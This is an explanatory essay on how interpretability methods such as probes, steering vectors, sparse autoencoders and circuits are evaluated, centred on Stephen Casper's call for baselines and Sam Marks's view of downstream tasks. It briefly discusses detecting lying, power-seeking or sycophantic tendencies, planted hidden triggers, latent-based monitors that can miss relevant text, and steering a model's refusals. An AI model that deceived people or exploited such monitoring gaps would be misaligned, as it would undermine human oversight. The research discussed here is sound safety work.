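# Benchmarks and baselines in interpretability: the demand from within AI alignment

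## Interpretability methods and the ways to test them

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks, mostly by studying what happens inside them. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose parameters, or weights, are set by an automatic training process. Developers design that process, but they almost never know how the finished network works. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, took up interpretability hoping to find dangerous tendencies in a model before they caused harm. From 2023 on, several people in the field began to ask whether the methods worked. As evidence, they wanted success on useful tasks, measured against simpler ways of doing the same tasks.

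### What the research is for

Much of the argument concerns mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with about thirty authors, gives a more practical definition, under which people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Sharkey and colleagues want to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, change the mechanisms that produce unwanted behaviour, and predict how a model will act in situations nobody has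 tried.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) wrote that safety calls for claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers the worst case on any input, whereas machine learning normally deals in average performance over a known range of inputs. Olah called the idea of reaching such claims through interpretability vague and highly speculative. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was more confident in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He described a future "brain scan" that would probably reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and gave 2027 as the company's target for reliably detecting most model problems. A reply on the forums, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, disputes that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, a view its author once held.

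### Where the work appeared

Much of this research never went through an academic journal. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of articles on image-recognition networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the series in the online journal Distill. Distill peer-reviewed articles and made the reviews of those it published public, although this series was an experimental format that collected invited short pieces and critical commentary. The journal stopped in July 2021. Its editors (2021), including Olah, cited burnout and argued that most authors would do better to publish their own work. They thought self-publication was faster and freer in format, and that informal comments from colleagues often helped more than a journal's referees. They also questioned how many errors peer review catches.

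Anthropic acted on that view with its Transformer Circuits pages, which began in December 2021 with the paper by Elhage and colleagues and carry long interactive articles alongside short notes. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the interpretability team asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, researchers shared most mechanistic interpretability work before mid-2023 on blogs, in chat groups, at invite-only workshops, and on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Some people in alignment argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

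One drawback was isolation from academic researchers who studied language, who had been looking inside neural networks since about 2016 and had already argued about baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early methods for reading linguistic information out of trained networks seemed to extract even more of it from random numbers. The results had looked like discoveries about the network until someone ran that control.

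### Probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. This list may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Researchers often study the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Below, $h = (h_1, \dots, h_d)$ stands for the activations of one token at one layer.

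A linear probe is a simple classifier on those numbers. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea as a way to study what the layers of a network contribute. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold:

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d, \qquad \text{flag the text if } s > t.$$

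With activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (1, 0.5, 2) and a threshold of 1, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the probe flags the text. The weights come from labelled examples. In a case from *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recorded activations while a model read true and false statements, then fitted a probe that separated the true statements from the false ones with 94% accuracy on a test set.

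Such a result shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but does not show that the model uses it. Olah gives the example of an image network with a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on that layer will find a "dog detector" because these features together predict a dog, even though the network does not form its own dog detector until a later layer.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The usual recipe starts from two sets of texts, $D_+$ with some property (polite replies, say) and $D_-$ without it. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives the standard formula, the difference in means:

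$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x).$$

The vector is calculated by averaging the activations over each set and subtracting one average from the other. To steer, one replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha u$ as the model writes, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the common methods, some of which use one pair of prompts and others many. The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, wanted or not. If the polite replies are also longer, the vector will partly encode length. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing as further contaminants.

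Probes and difference-in-means vectors both require the researcher to name the property in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find properties nobody has named. The obvious way to do that would be to inspect single neurons, but Olah and colleagues found neurons that answer to unrelated things, including one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Their explanation was that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. An SAE is a second, smaller piece of machinery, which researchers train on the model's activations to undo the mixing. It has two parts:

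$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{e}h + b_{e}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{d}z + b_{d}.$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activations into a much longer list $z$, whose entries are the latents; ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder, on the right, tries to rebuild the original activations from the latents that remain. In the basic form that *SAEBench* (2025) describes, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

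with the columns of $W_d$ held at a fixed length. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity among the latents and so pushes most of them to zero. The two pull against each other: a large $\lambda$ gives a short list of active latents and a rough copy of the activations, and a small $\lambda$ gives a closer copy that takes many more latents to describe.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

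The training objective does not refer to human understanding. *SAEBench* points out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every activation pattern its own latent, reconstruct everything perfectly with one latent active at a time, and explain nothing. After training, a person or another language model labels a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, count a label that rests only on such selected examples as weak evidence. They want the label to predict activity on unseen text, including text where the latent should be inactive. Templeton and colleagues could check that their bridge latent was active on text about the bridge, but had more trouble measuring how reliably a latent responds to all the text that fits its label. Failures to respond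 matter a great deal when a latent is used as an alarm. Anthropic, for example, reports that its team finds latents in transcripts of worrying behaviour and then uses them as probes on other transcripts.

A circuit is a set of features inside a network, together with the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. Olah and colleagues traced one in an image network, where a car detector takes input from wheel detectors at the bottom of its field of view and window detectors at the top. Amodei describes a chain of features that a language model uses to answer a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". Claims like these can be tested and proven wrong, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

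### The vocabulary of evaluation

In 2020 Olah and colleagues observed that interpretability researchers did not agree on how to judge their results. Some wanted a benchmark, and others wanted studies with human users. Olah and colleagues preferred to work as natural scientists do, by making claims about a network and trying to refute them.

A downstream task is one whose goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as finding the messages that ask for medical advice. Reconstructing activations with few latents does not meet this definition. A baseline is a simpler or standard method that attempts the same task, such as a linear probe or a plain written instruction to the model. A benchmark fixes a set of tasks and scoring rules so that different groups can compare methods on equal terms.

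Ground truth is an independently known right answer. Human labels can supply it for a detector, but it is mostly missing for explanations of a language model, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Researchers therefore sometimes create ground truth by training a model to have a chosen flaw, or by generating artificial data from known features and checking whether an SAE recovers them. An out-of-distribution test uses a different kind of data than the method was trained on. Alignment researchers care about these tests because a safeguard has to work in situations its designers did not foresee.

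### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to send every message that asks for medical advice to a human reviewer. A researcher finds an SAE latent labeled "medical questions", sets a threshold, and tests it on 1,000 English messages, 200 of which ask for medical advice. The latent classifies 950 messages correctly. The researcher then adds comparisons and repeats the test on 1,000 Spanish messages with the same proportion of medical requests. All the figures are invented.

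| Method | English messages | Spanish messages |
|---|---|---|
| Never flag anything | 80% | 80% |
| English keyword filter | 94% | 80% |
| SAE latent with a threshold | 95% | 93% |
| Linear probe trained on English labels | 98% | 90% |

The rule in the top row does nothing and still gets 80%, because 800 of the messages are ordinary. The latent's 95% is therefore an improvement of 15 points.

The keyword filter flags any message with "symptom", "dose" or one of twenty similar words. It needs no access to the model, and anyone could write it in a few minutes. Out of a thousand messages, it classifies ten fewer correctly than the latent does. Suppose the two methods disagree on 60 messages, and the latent is right on 35 of them and the filter on 25. If neither method were better, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. The latent still works as a detector,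 but its English score is no longer a reason to train an SAE for this job.

The probe reads the same activations as the SAE and gets 98%, so the activations contain more information about medical requests than this one latent captures. For a fair comparison, both methods need the same labels, because the researcher also used labels to pick the latent and set its threshold. If they used the test messages to pick the best of many thousands of latents, the 95% is inflated. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for matched supervision and for checks that no test data has leaked into the choice of method.

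In the Spanish messages, however, the English keywords almost never occur, so the filter does no better than the rule that flags nothing. The probe drops eight points and the latent only two, which puts the latent ahead. If that held up on other languages and topics, it would be a real argument for the SAE, and a test on English alone would have missed it. But the table doesn't show whether the model relies on the latent when it answers a medical question. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat usefulness on a task and faithfulness to the model's own computation as separate claims that need separate tests.

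### The dispute

Researchers disagree about how much weight comparisons like these should carry. Critics, among them the computer scientist Stephen Casper, argue that interpretability has relied too much on persuasive examples, and that a method should earn confidence by beating simple alternatives at a task people need done. Other researchers regard the field as a young science. They expect understanding to come before usefulness and worry that early benchmarks will reward shallow methods. Olah wrote in 2023 that the field would probably learn more if researchers followed their own taste than if they worked backwards from safety goals. A third group agrees that methods should be tested but doubts that a score on a task can show whether an explanation is true.

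## Stephen Casper's engineering critique, 2023 to 2024

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that researchers should judge interpretability the way engineers judge tools. He published twelve posts on the research forums in early 2023 and two more in 2024. He was criticising his own field, since he and several colleagues had surveyed more than 300 works on the internal structure of neural networks in 2022, and one of the weak evaluations he describes comes from a paper he co-wrote. He complained that almost every plan for safe AI included interpretability tools, but engineers working on real problems hardly used them.

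### Why the tools have to compete

Casper begins with the lack of ground truth for explanations of large networks. Researchers do not agree on what else would make an interpretation good. He proposes judging an interpretation as an engineer would, by how useful it is.

Someone who studies networks out of curiosity could reasonably reject that premise, but Casper is criticizing work that people justify by its value for safety. In a May 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, he described interpretability as a way to find faults in models and guide their repair. By that standard, an accurate explanation fails if it never helps anyone find or repair a fault.

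His second premise is that a tool's usefulness depends on the alternatives. An engineer with a faulty model does not mind whether the repair comes from studying circuits, collecting better training data or writing a better test. Casper therefore thinks "interpretability" is not a very useful category for an engineer. Interpretability tools are interchangeable with every other technique for describing, testing and fixing models, and have to be judged against all of them, including simple, routine ones.

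He illustrates this with a parable based on a real failure. In 2015 a Google photo app labelled many pictures of Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines that Alice, a brilliant mechanistic researcher, works out which neurons and weights process human and gorilla faces, and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. Another researcher edits the model based on her hypothesis, but the edit causes new errors. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, notices how few Black people are in it, and suggests retraining on a more representative set, which mostly solves the problem. Casper concludes that people should judge all methods by the same standard and give Alice no extra credit for doing harder or more interesting work.

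He also gives readers a way to catch themselves doing this. He asks them to imagine hearing that researchers had used circuits to find and remove the neurons behind a model's biases, label the kinds of input on which it tends to fail, or rediscover hidden triggers that someone had planted in it. Many people in the field would be impressed, but researchers using other methods had already done all three, and few people in alignment had treated those results as breakthroughs.

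The rule also counts against some popular methods outside mechanistic interpretability, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's output. A researcher has to look at particular examples to use one, and Casper argues that they could learn as much by running the model on test inputs and noting which features go with which behaviour. He accepts that the maps have indirect uses, for example in training methods that make networks harder to fool.

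Casper told Filan that ordinary test sets can miss dangerous behaviour that appears only on very unusual inputs, and can even reward a model for learning the biases in its data. He thinks interpretability is one of the few approaches that might expose such behaviour, and he wants researchers to demonstrate this advantage on a task that requires it.

Filan asked Casper why he did not put more weight on a basic science of neural networks. Casper replied that powerful systems might arrive soon, and people would then need working tools quickly. He also thought that most interpretability research in AI safety was already basic science, so a push towards applications would only make the balance more even. Applications also give feedback, because someone who explores a network may learn something valuable, but it's hard to tell until somebody uses the knowledge.

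Filan then suggested that a good enough theory of deep learning might let people predict what a training method will produce, without inspecting each finished model. Casper had no objection in principle, but he was doubtful because theory had rarely led progress in deep learning. He added that people had been making similar promises about interpretability since about 2017 without, in his view, any remarkable progress from basic science. He admitted that this was a very general claim. Six years is also a short time to judge a line of basic research, so the point about feedback seems stronger to me.

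### Three kinds of evaluation

Casper sorts evaluations into three kinds and illustrates all three with the same hypothetical neuron. In his example, a researcher generates an image that strongly activates a neuron in an image-recognition network, and the image looks like dogs. If the researcher concludes from the image alone that the neuron detects dogs, the evaluation rests on intuition. That conclusion may well be right, but it is still a hypothesis.

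Next the researcher runs photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things. This test could have failed, so it is better than intuition. Casper still calls it weak and ad hoc, because a neuron can correlate with dogs while doing something much more complicated. Finally the researcher removes the neuron, and the network can no longer recognise dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of picture, but still does everything else as well as before. Casper accepts this as meaningful evidence, since the interpretation let the researcher make a precise change to the network.

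The final test satisfies his first premise but not quite his second. To show that the method is competitive, the researcher would also have to make the network forget dogs in some ordinary way, such as further training, and compare the resources used and the side effects. Casper's example leaves out this step, which he made an explicit requirement in 2024.

Yang and colleagues (2019) had proposed "persuadability", roughly how satisfying people find an explanation, as a formal criterion. Elhage and colleagues (2022) judged whether a network was more interpretable by how easily people could form hypotheses about its neurons. Casper worries about such intuitive standards partly because researchers who aim for them will favour methods that explain simple mechanisms and will tend to show the best cases. People who rely on a safety tool also need to know how it performs in average and bad cases.

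Using numbers doesn't automatically solve this. Casper cites one of his own papers, on clusters of neurons, which used only proxy measures that nobody had connected to a practical goal. Another common shortcut is to score a method on the quantity it was trained to optimise, such as an SAE's reconstruction error. Because the field has no shared tests, researchers can also pick a measure that makes their method look good.

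For the third kind of evaluation, Casper wants tasks in which a tool helps someone do one of the following:

- **predict** how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, for example by finding inputs that make it fail;
- **control** the model through deliberate edits, for example to remove a hidden behaviour;
- **replace** the model, or a part of it, with something simpler that does the same nontrivial job, such as a short program or a decision tree.

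He argues that these three types cover every possibility, since one can work with a system's inputs, work on the system itself, or get rid of it. He and several colleagues had built a benchmark of the first type, in which people used interpretability tools to look for planted triggers.

To show how rarely researchers met this standard, Casper searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, for titles containing "interpretability", and found four. Kong and Chaudhuri studied how individual training examples influence a type of generative model, but used no baseline. Arenas and colleagues proposed a logical language for describing models and measured only how fast it ran on decision trees. Pan and colleagues sped up an image model by skipping redundant parts of the picture, and called the resulting explanations "obviously" better than others based on how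 they looked. Ismail and colleagues measured the quality of their saliency maps, but compared them only with a random baseline, not with any earlier method. Casper judged that none of the four connected its method to anything of practical value.

Casper took every paper the search returned, so he can't have picked the worst. But four papers show little about a field. If half of all interpretability papers met his standard, four random papers would all fail about 6% of the time, and if 30% met it, about 24%. The four were not a random sample either, because the search missed every paper that used another word in its title. One of the four was not about neural networks, and Casper alone did the grading. The check supports the claim that good evaluation was not universal in 2021. His broader claim rests more on the survey of 300 works, in which he and his colleagues found that cherry-picking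 was common.

### Four charges against mechanistic work

Casper then made four criticisms of the mechanistic research that alignment groups favoured, much of it from Distill or inspired by it. He said that at least one applied to every paper he discussed.

The first was cherry-picking. Feature visualisation generates an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The best-known article on it, by Olah and colleagues in 2017, opened with striking and easily described pictures. Casper invited readers to look at random neurons in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of such images, where the typical picture is much harder to describe. He had a similar objection to the circuits in *Zoom In*. A large network contains so many possible groups of neurons that a long enough search will find some that seem to form a sensible mechanism. *Zoom In* presented selected circuits without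 correcting for the number considered.

In the 2017 article, Olah and colleagues argued from generated images that one neuron responded to cats, foxes and car hoods, then confirmed this with real dataset pictures that strongly activated it. Casper asked why one shouldn't simply use the real pictures. Borowski and colleagues (2020) had asked people to predict how a neuron would respond to new images, and people did better with dataset examples, a simple baseline, than with images generated by one of the field's signature techniques.

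A commenter pointed out that the 2017 article had already given a reason to use visualisations alongside dataset examples. Two neurons may respond to similar photographs for different reasons, and a generated image can show which aspect of the photographs each one responds to. Casper accepted that visualisation can add something to dataset examples, and said he had never heard anyone claim that it was better on its own. He still thought a test on a task would have made a much stronger case. The experiment by Borowski and colleagues counts only against visualisation as a replacement for dataset examples, and leaves open whether people do best with both.

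Casper's second criticism was that researchers studied toy problems. His list included curve detection in image networks, modular (clock-style) addition in a one-layer transformer, and induction heads, which are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. His most detailed example was the work of Wang and colleagues (2022) on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop, John gives something to someone, and the model must name the recipient. The circuit they identified finds all the names, drops any that occur twice, and outputs the remaining one, which is Mary.

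Casper wrote a sentence on which that procedure fails. Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the procedure picks Alice, but the right answer is Charlie. Casper found that GPT-2 small gets it right, so the model must have some way of handling such sentences that the published explanation doesn't cover. The example shows how much researchers can miss by choosing a narrow task, though it doesn't refute the circuit for the sentences Wang and colleagues used.

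Casper also complained that the papers did not explain how researchers chose their tasks. If researchers try several tasks and publish only the one that works out neatly, the result looks more general than it is. A task whose solution is simple enough to guess also gives the researcher an unrealistic advantage. People use neural networks for problems they cannot write a program to solve, and Casper expected dangerous failures to come from mechanisms of that harder kind.

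Casper's third criticism is that the methods scale poorly. In most of these projects, experts spent a long time devising a hypothesis about a mechanism and then testing it. Casper considers devising the hypothesis the hard step, comparable to writing a program from examples of its behaviour, and thinks toy problems had let researchers avoid it. He argued that automating this step was the only mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise. One commenter thought that was too strict, because people's ideas are useful and a method can still scale if the human effort it needs grows very slowly as networks get bigger.

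Casper's last criticism was that mechanistic interpretability had not produced competitive tools for any practical problem. He warned that finding a circuit that performs a task is less impressive than it sounds, because Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) had shown that just deleting the weights that don't help can make a network do a task. A researcher who reduces a model to the parts that matter for some behaviour may therefore have built a small new network instead of discovering how the original works.

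Casper thought that alignment researchers had reinvented or renamed several existing lines of work. For example, they wrote about networks that mix several concepts in one neuron, while other researchers had long studied much the same problem under the name "disentanglement". This isolation made fair comparisons less likely, because researchers can't use a rival method as a baseline if they don't know about it.

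### What he conceded

Casper said that exploratory research is essential and that engineers do it all the time. He objected to how much of interpretability research was exploratory, and to researchers who blurred the line between exploring and building something that would make a system safer. He thought anyone doing exploratory work should be able to explain how it might lead to a practical method.

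Despite his four charges, Casper thought all of the individual papers made fairly compelling cases for their hypotheses. He found that the studies of curve detection and modular addition left little room for doubt. He praised Wang and colleagues for testing the effects of removing parts of the circuit, but wished they had then used what they had learned, for example to debug a model.

Casper conceded much less on verification. Olah hoped that interpretability might one day support claims about what a model will never do. Casper thought this unlikely, because tiny changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, regularly make networks behave in unexpected ways. Researchers had been trying for years to prove guarantees about networks by other means, but those methods had not entered ordinary engineering practice either.

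Based on these criticisms, Casper called for more benchmarks, more attempts to find faults in deployed systems, and automatic translation of networks into programs. He also wanted researchers to combine tools. Progress in image recognition during the 2010s had come from combining many improvements, and he saw no reason to expect a single interpretability method to be enough.

### Ten forecasts about one paper

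On 5 May 2024 Casper tested his view by forecasting what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out later that month, and Casper graded it the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024). The full wording of the forecasts is still available on the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

For each forecast with probability $p$, the paper earned $1-p$ if it did the thing and $-p$ if it did not.

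| Forecast | Probability | Happened | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inspect what activates the latents and find it coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Edits using latents picked because they look interpretable | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats standard efficient methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
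| Running the model through its SAE removes abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in that data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Using the SAE to detect anomalies without special training | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Training the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE latents | 10% | No | −0.10 |
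| Making arbitrary edits that nobody chose for convenience | 5% | No | −0.05 |

The three successes add up to 0.26 and the seven failures to −1.00, which gives Casper's total of −0.74. The rule amounts to counting what the paper did and subtracting what he expected:

$$\text{score} = (\text{number that happened}) - \sum_i p_i = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74.$$

Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, but the shortfall is small. If the forecasts were independent, his probabilities implied a 33% chance that none of the last seven things would happen. The score also gives every item equal weight, and it rates the paper rather than the accuracy of Casper's forecasts. Those forecasts were good, since everything he had rated above 50% happened and nothing else did.

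The pattern of hits and misses is more informative than the total. Casper had expected the first three because earlier papers had done similar things, and he did not think any of them would show that SAEs were better than other tools. For most of the rest, he had named the method an SAE would need to beat. For example, Anthropic could have impressed him by fixing a harmful behaviour only if its fix worked better than screening the training data.

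Traders bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to no. This result adds little evidence, because three of the items had already happened, so a yes required five of the seven that Casper had thought unlikely, and only 18 people traded. The market's creator presumed that the answer was no and gave people a short time to argue otherwise.

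### The charge of safety washing

In *EIS XIII* Casper called the experiments in Anthropic's paper brilliant, but wrote that he was starting to wonder whether "safety washing", the wish to look responsible, explained the company's interpretability work better than practical safety did. He described the experiments as streetlight demos, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In such demos, researchers show a method on a case they chose because the method was likely to work there.

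Casper's evidence included the lack of baselines in Anthropic's paper. He also objected to its broad claims, such as that SAEs produce interpretable features for large models, and to its omission of earlier research on how convincing interpretations can mislead. He argued that peer review would normally catch such problems, but that Anthropic did not take part in it. Meanwhile, the company promoted the paper heavily, and a New York Times article appeared the same day.

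The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told policymakers that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Casper thought that sweeping statements from Anthropic had made this misunderstanding more likely. Several commenters answered that the firm was to blame. Anthropic's paper has a section on the team's inability to evaluate its results properly, and Olah had told the Times that many challenges remained. John Carmack, who had signed one of the firm's letters, later said that he had not proofread it and admitted that the claim was false. Casper called these points basically fair but still held his view.

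Other replies defended the paper as research. Nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model, and one commenter pointed out that outsiders could run the missing comparisons later but not the scaling experiment. Another asked why steering Claude with SAE latents did not count as a practical task. Casper said a fair test would start from a list of edits somebody else had chosen, and then compare the SAE with fine-tuning, ordinary steering and other ways of making the same changes.

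He admitted that such a comparison would be awkward, because an SAE takes a lot of computing power to train before anyone can make the first edit. But according to *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, Anthropic noted that it has to train an SAE only once per model, after which each new search takes little computing power and may turn up things nobody was looking for. Whether an SAE uses more computing power than the alternatives therefore depends on how many searches or edits people make with it, so a benchmark with only a few tasks could make the method look worse than it is.

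Some commenters agreed with much of the criticism. One asked whether turning down the latents for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) would improve a model's results on existing sycophancy benchmarks. The same commenter looked at a latent for danger from AI and found that some passages that barely activated it were plainly about that subject. The commenter said the example was hand-picked, but it suggests that a monitor that flags only strong activations would miss relevant text.

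The replies don't refute Casper's technical point, since nobody produced a comparison in which the SAE beat a standard method. He also suspected that the company was polishing its image, but one would also expect missing baselines and eager publicity from researchers who sincerely believe, as Olah does, that understanding has to come before usefulness. Casper offered nothing to distinguish the two explanations, and he presented the charge as a growing worry, not a finding.

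### Five tiers, and a second round of forecasts

In October 2024 Casper replaced his three kinds of evaluation with five tiers of rigour:

1. **Pontification.** Researchers look at their results and assert what they mean.
2. **Basic science.** They use an interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction comes true.
3. **Streetlight or toy demos.** They accomplish a useful type of task, but on a toy problem or a case that suits the method.
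4. **Useful engineering.** They show that a tool does a useful task better than other techniques, or does something that other techniques cannot.
5. **Net safety benefit.** They show that the tool reduces risk by more than it helps to make AI systems more powerful.

The baseline separates the third tier from the fourth. The dog neuron would reach only the third. Casper also put there the version of Claude that Anthropic had modified to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, and work by Arditi and colleagues, who controlled whether a model refused requests by changing its activations along one direction. He placed *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks and colleagues, high in the same tier because they had removed a gender bias from a small model without using labels that pointed to it.

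Casper thought that one project had just reached the fourth tier. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught them to expert players, who improved. Casper believed this would have been hard to do any other way. Nobody had tried the alternatives, so his judgement was weaker evidence than a measured comparison, and deciding what reached the fourth tier was still partly a matter of opinion.

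Nothing had reached the fifth tier. Commenters in 2023 had asked whether interpretability might speed up dangerous capabilities, and Casper now wondered whether he had worried too much about the field's failures compared with the risks of its success. He expected the tools to help defenders more than attackers, because removing an ability from a model should be easier than adding one. But he had little confidence that AI companies would use them only for safety, or that outsiders could tell whether they did.

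He was more hopeful about usefulness. Neel Nanda, who led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had opened a prediction market on whether SAEs would beat baselines on a downstream task within a year. Casper thought the market's 63% was too low. He also made eight new forecasts about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind, each requiring success against suitable baselines. He gave a 60% chance to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data, compared with 25% for a similar item in May. The other seven forecasts ranged from 10% to 20%.

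Rohin Shah of DeepMind objected to the form of these forecasts. He wrote that if his team got good results on any one of the eight, it would probably publish a paper on that alone. The next paper might also report failures, or have nothing to do with practical uses. Because the contents of a single paper depend on arbitrary publishing decisions, Shah advised Casper to forecast what would happen by a certain date.

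Casper's probabilities added up to 165%, which means he expected the next paper to do 1.65 of the eight things on average. He told Shah that this seemed about right. But under his scoring rule, a paper that did only one of them, even superbly, would get 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, nearly as bad as the score he had given Anthropic. Casper partly agreed and promised not to complain too much about a paper that did one thing really well. This was less of a problem for the May forecasts because they concerned a particular paper that was about to appear.

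In 2025, DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Shah and Nanda. It described work that they did not consider suitable for a paper, much of it from a project that tested whether SAEs were useful on downstream tasks.

Casper co-wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in September 2025. The large group of contributors also included Nanda and, from Anthropic, Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey. The review's practical definition of understanding is close to what Casper had asked for in 2023, but it omits his further demand that researchers do better than someone using a simpler method.

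## Beating a baseline as evidence that an insight is real

Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, also wants interpretability methods to compete with simpler ones, but he cares less than Casper about whether the task is useful and accepts toy tasks. In an August 2024 talk, which he wrote up in March 2025, he argued that researchers who think they have understood something about a network should use that understanding to do a task better than anyone can without it. If they succeed, the insight is less likely to be illusory or trivial.

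The task has to be a downstream one. Marks gives the example of making a model more honest. Someone with a new method for this should compare it with telling the model to be honest, putting a few examples of honesty in the prompt, and fine-tuning on those examples. Finding a circuit doesn't count, because by definition only interpretability can do it, so there is no outside method to beat. Marks wanted more researchers, though not all, to attempt downstream tasks.

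In Casper's parable of Alice and Bob, Bob's retraining matters because it fixed the photo classifier. Marks would also want to know what was wrong with Alice's hypothesis, since the edit based on it caused new errors. Marks accepts a toy demonstration, which reaches only the third of Casper's five tiers, if no other method does as well under the same conditions.

### Illusory and unimportant insights

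Marks's favourite example of an illusory insight is the saliency map. One way to make such a map is to cover each part of an image in turn and measure how far the network's confidence in its answer drops. In an example from The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition*, covering the top centre of a picture of a doberman cut the confidence from 95% to 67%, more than covering any other part. With better-shaped regions, the map highlights the dog's face, ears and tail. Covering regions one at a time is slow because the network has to run again for each one. Many other methods estimate each pixel's influence by working backwards through the network from its answer.

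Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several of these faster methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. This should ruin any map that shows what the network learned, but with some methods the map hardly changed. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and some methods again produced much the same maps. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs neither a network nor training data. People expect a network to use a bird's outline, eye and beak, which are also where the edges are.

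Not every method failed, as maps from the plain gradient (how much the answer changes with each pixel) did depend on the trained weights. After the talk, the computer scientist Martin Wattenberg told Marks about researchers who had used saliency maps to notice that some of their images had the label written inside them. The lesson is therefore limited to some popular methods, whose maps had almost nothing to do with the network even though people could not tell by looking.

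Researchers now know to run such controls, but Marks points out that they invented most of them only after a new kind of claim had appeared. He hopes downstream tasks will also catch illusions for which nobody has yet thought of a control. For example, an edge detector that passes for an explanation should fail to help with such a task.

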